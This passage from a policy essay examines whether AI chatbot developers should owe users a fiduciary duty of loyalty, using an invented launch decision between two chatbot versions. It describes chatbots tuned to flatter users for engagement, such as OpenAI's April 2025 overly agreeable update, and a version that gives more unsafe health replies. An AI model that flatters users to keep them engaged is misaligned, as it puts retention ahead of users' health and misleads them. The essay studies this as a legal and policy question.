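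A licensing exam could test whether a model correctly identifies when a patient should stop a drug, but not whether the company had tuned it to renew more prescriptions. A company that earned a fee for each renewal would earn nothing when its model told a patient to stop. Some human prescribers face the same temptation, and the fear of losing their careers helps to restrain them. That fear can't restrain a model, so a licence would have to bind the company or a named clinician. The licensing board would also need a rule for updates, since the company might replace the approved version within a month. Still, licensing would supply the sanction that Mittelstadt found missing from AI development, because a board could stop a product from treating people.

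Existing association policy, which Tyroch's resolution reprints, would achieve some of this without a licence. Under this policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for its failures and carry suitable insurance. Developers should also use people's prompts mainly to improve the tool, not simply to raise its revenue. The rule on prompts is hard to apply when the same thumbs-up data can serve both purposes.

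### The argument for loyalty

The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies are in a similar position to doctors and lawyers. Users give these companies sensitive information, can't see what the companies do with it, and depend on services the companies encourage them to trust. Balkin concluded that these companies should owe users a duty of loyalty, though a narrower one than a doctor's.

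Chatbots strengthen this argument because they talk like advisers. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, contends that a company that designs a chatbot to seem attentive and competent takes on an adviser's responsibilities. The company could still pursue engagement, but it would have to put the user's best interest first. Erickson relies partly on chatbots disclosing their conflicts of interest, which may not help much, given the experiment in which advisers exaggerated more after disclosing theirs.

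*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) develops the argument most fully. A developer controls a chatbot's manner, its memory and when it intervenes, which can all affect a user's welfare. Users can't check how the developer uses that control, and over months they come to rely on the chatbot. Employers have similar power over employees without owing them a fiduciary duty, so Lange also requires an undertaking, an express or implied promise to act in the other person's interest. A developer makes such a promise through a chatbot that shows constant concern for the user, and fiduciary law can enforce an undertaking even if the contract denies it.

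The case for these duties depends largely on whether a chatbot's friendly manner amounts to a promise. The case is strong for Replika, which has advertised its companion as "always on your side". It is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot that tells users to see a doctor. Lange thinks such a chatbot still qualifies if someone has used it for months, customised it and entrusted it with personal information. Courts might disagree, and Erickson acknowledges that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to chatbots.

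### Which measures create a conflict

Lange distinguishes three kinds of measure that a developer might use to improve a chatbot. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of measure | Example | Lange's view |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the user | Whether the user sleeps better after a month | No conflict |
| Satisfaction | A thumbs up | An imperfect substitute for benefit, so at first a question of competence |
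| Engagement tied to retention or revenue | Whether the user renews | A conflict of interest |

A developer that relies on user satisfaction becomes disloyal if it knows that satisfaction is a misleading measure but doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. By this test, OpenAI's April 2025 update looks more like incompetence than disloyalty, at least if the company's explanation is accurate. A similar release would be harder to excuse now that OpenAI has given that explanation.

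Lange also argues that a developer can breach its duty of loyalty without harming anyone. A trustee who puts a trust's money into her own business is in breach even if the business does well, because her judgment was conflicted. This standard is stricter than medicine's usual view that a conflict of interest is a situation to manage. Applied consistently, Lange's standard would put many fee-for-service doctors in breach.

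The developer should eliminate the conflict if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and stop the activity if both fail. To neutralise the conflict, Lange would separate the teams responsible for usage targets from the teams that decide how the chatbot treats users. Independent reviewers would check the second group's decisions, and the developer would record its reasons.

Lange considers this harder for AI companies than for financial advisers, because the engagement measure may be part of what the model learns to maximise. It is easier in another way, because a company can keep its revenue figures from the people who make clinical judgments, whereas a doctor who owns part of a scanning centre can't forget about the income from it.

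### The remedy in a launch decision

In this invented example, a company with 10 million users has to choose between two versions of its chatbot.

| Result of a 30-day test | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users still active on day 30 | 42.0% | 40.5% |
| Rated replies that got a thumbs up | 91% | 88% |
| Health conversations that clinicians judged unsafe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Users who later said the advice had helped | 70% | 72% |

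In an ordinary company, a product manager with a growth target might see all four rows. Version A would keep 150,000 more users. The clinicians reviewed only a sample of conversations, so the difference in the last row might be chance. The manager releases A and promises, perhaps sincerely, to look into the unsafe replies.

Under Lange's remedy, a separate team makes the decision. Its pay doesn't depend on usage, and in this example it doesn't see the first row. It chooses B because A would produce about 18,000 more unsafe conversations per million health conversations. The team records its reasons. If the chief executive overrules the team, that goes into the record too, and an outside reviewer reads the record.

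The separation could still fail if engineers had trained both versions on thumbs-up ratings, because the team might then be choosing between two that flatter users. The team therefore needs to control the reward signals as well as the release. It may also need to know why people leave, since someone who quits because B lectures her about salt loses whatever help it gave her. Interviews with former users could reveal their reasons without showing the team how much revenue their departure cost.

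Investment banking offers some evidence on how well separation works. American regulators imposed it in 2003, after analysts had recommended shares in companies that their own banks wanted as clients. In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009), Kadan, Madureira and colleagues found that after the rules took effect, analysts with such ties were no more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones.

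### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal. They argued that directors already owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, and can't also put users first if the company earns money by keeping them engaged.

The usual reply is that directors may pursue profit only within the law. If the law requires a company to be loyal to its users, its directors serve stockholders by complying, much as they do when the company pays its taxes. Banks that manage trusts already owe loyalty to the trusts' beneficiaries while their directors answer to stockholders.

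This shows that the two duties can coexist, but not that they will work well together when the company's main product depends on engagement. A strict duty might forbid such a business, while a weak one might change little and make the company look more trustworthy than it is. Many American states were worried enough about divided loyalty to restrict ordinary companies from practising medicine through employed doctors, though with many exceptions. Lange responds by limiting the duty to long-term use of AI assistants and treating it as an addition to regulation. A company funded by subscriptions could probably meet the duty more easily than one funded by adverts.

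### Who decides what is best for the user

A duty to serve someone's best interest could make a chatbot overbearing. Erickson responds that it should behave like an adviser and refuse only requests that are illegal or seriously unethical. If asked about vaping, for example, it could mention the risks and still answer the question.

Lange instead protects users' choices through another fiduciary duty, good faith. In one of Lange's examples, a developer makes an assistant push back more, believing this is better for users and accepting that engagement will fall. Lange considers this a breach of good faith because users had come to rely on the assistant and did not authorise the developer to reshape it.

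That does not necessarily rule out Version B, because Lange's example involves no sign of harm, whereas clinicians had found unsafe replies in Version A. When a change rests mainly on the developer's own view of what is good for users, Lange would require stronger reasons and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, similarly favours regulating design features over content and leaving users some options.

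A setting that lets users choose a more agreeable version works well for someone who dislikes lectures, but not for someone in a manic episode, who may choose it because he is ill. Doctors have trouble distinguishing such cases even when they can examine the patient. Lange would let reviewers with no commercial interest check where the developer draws the line.

### When a chatbot acts as a clinician

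A user can switch from asking about a recipe to describing chest pain in one sentence, so a general-purpose chatbot may not detect when a clinician's duties apply. A company could meet much of a duty of loyalty without such detection. If it keeps retention targets from shaping the chatbot's answers, users benefit whether or not their questions concern health. Other duties, such as urging someone to call an ambulance, do require the chatbot to detect the situation. The law could require reasonable efforts to do so, and OpenAI's advertising policy already commits the company to identifying sensitive health conversations.

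Lange's proposal has the opposite gap. It covers only extended use, so someone who asks a single question about chest pain would get no fiduciary protection. An ordinary duty of care could cover that person.

### People who have no other help

The University of Minnesota's *APA Health Advisory Warns Against Generative AI Chatbots for Mental Health Care* notes that chatbots appeal to people who can't afford or find professional care. These people would lose the most if heavy duties drove companies away, and the closure of Woebot suggests that this could happen. The risk is greatest with rules like those the Future of Life Institute proposes, which would hold companies liable for harm they could not reasonably have prevented.

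A duty of loyalty carries less of this risk because it restricts a company's motives more than the help it can offer. A company could still answer questions about antidepressants if it stopped tuning the answers to keep people using its product. It might then earn less and offer fewer free messages, which would be a loss to some patients. Legislators could apply the duty to the largest companies first and, as JCOTS recommends for chatbot laws generally, review its effects.

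### What corporate form adds

Public benefit status lets directors accept lower profits for users' sake, but gives users no right to sue if directors don't. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, only stockholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance interests, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Most investors have little reason to object when a company profits too much from lonely users. But a foundation or pension fund could afford $2 million of shares in a listed AI company and might be willing to sue.

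A trust that elects directors, like Anthropic's, can put people on the board who depend less on investors' approval and so may find it easier to choose Version B. These directors would first have to hear about the choice, and the company could help by having the team that decides how the chatbot treats users report directly to them. Users also can't compel either the trustees or the directors to act.

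OpenAI has a stronger arrangement on paper. When it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that, on safety and security issues, its directors would consider only its mission and not stockholders' financial interests. This resembles a duty of loyalty to the mission that public officials can enforce. It is unclear whether an overly agreeable chatbot counts as a safety issue under the agreement, but OpenAI promised after the April 2025 update to treat such behaviour like other safety risks before a launch, which suggests that it does.

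A legal duty of loyalty to users would add a useful remedy, because courts can make a disloyal fiduciary give up its profits even if nobody suffered a loss. Users would not have to prove that a chatbot made them ill. In the invented launch, the company's test shows that Version A kept 150,000 more users, which would help a court estimate the profit. But users would first have to find out how the company made its choice, so the law would also need to let a regulator or court see the records.
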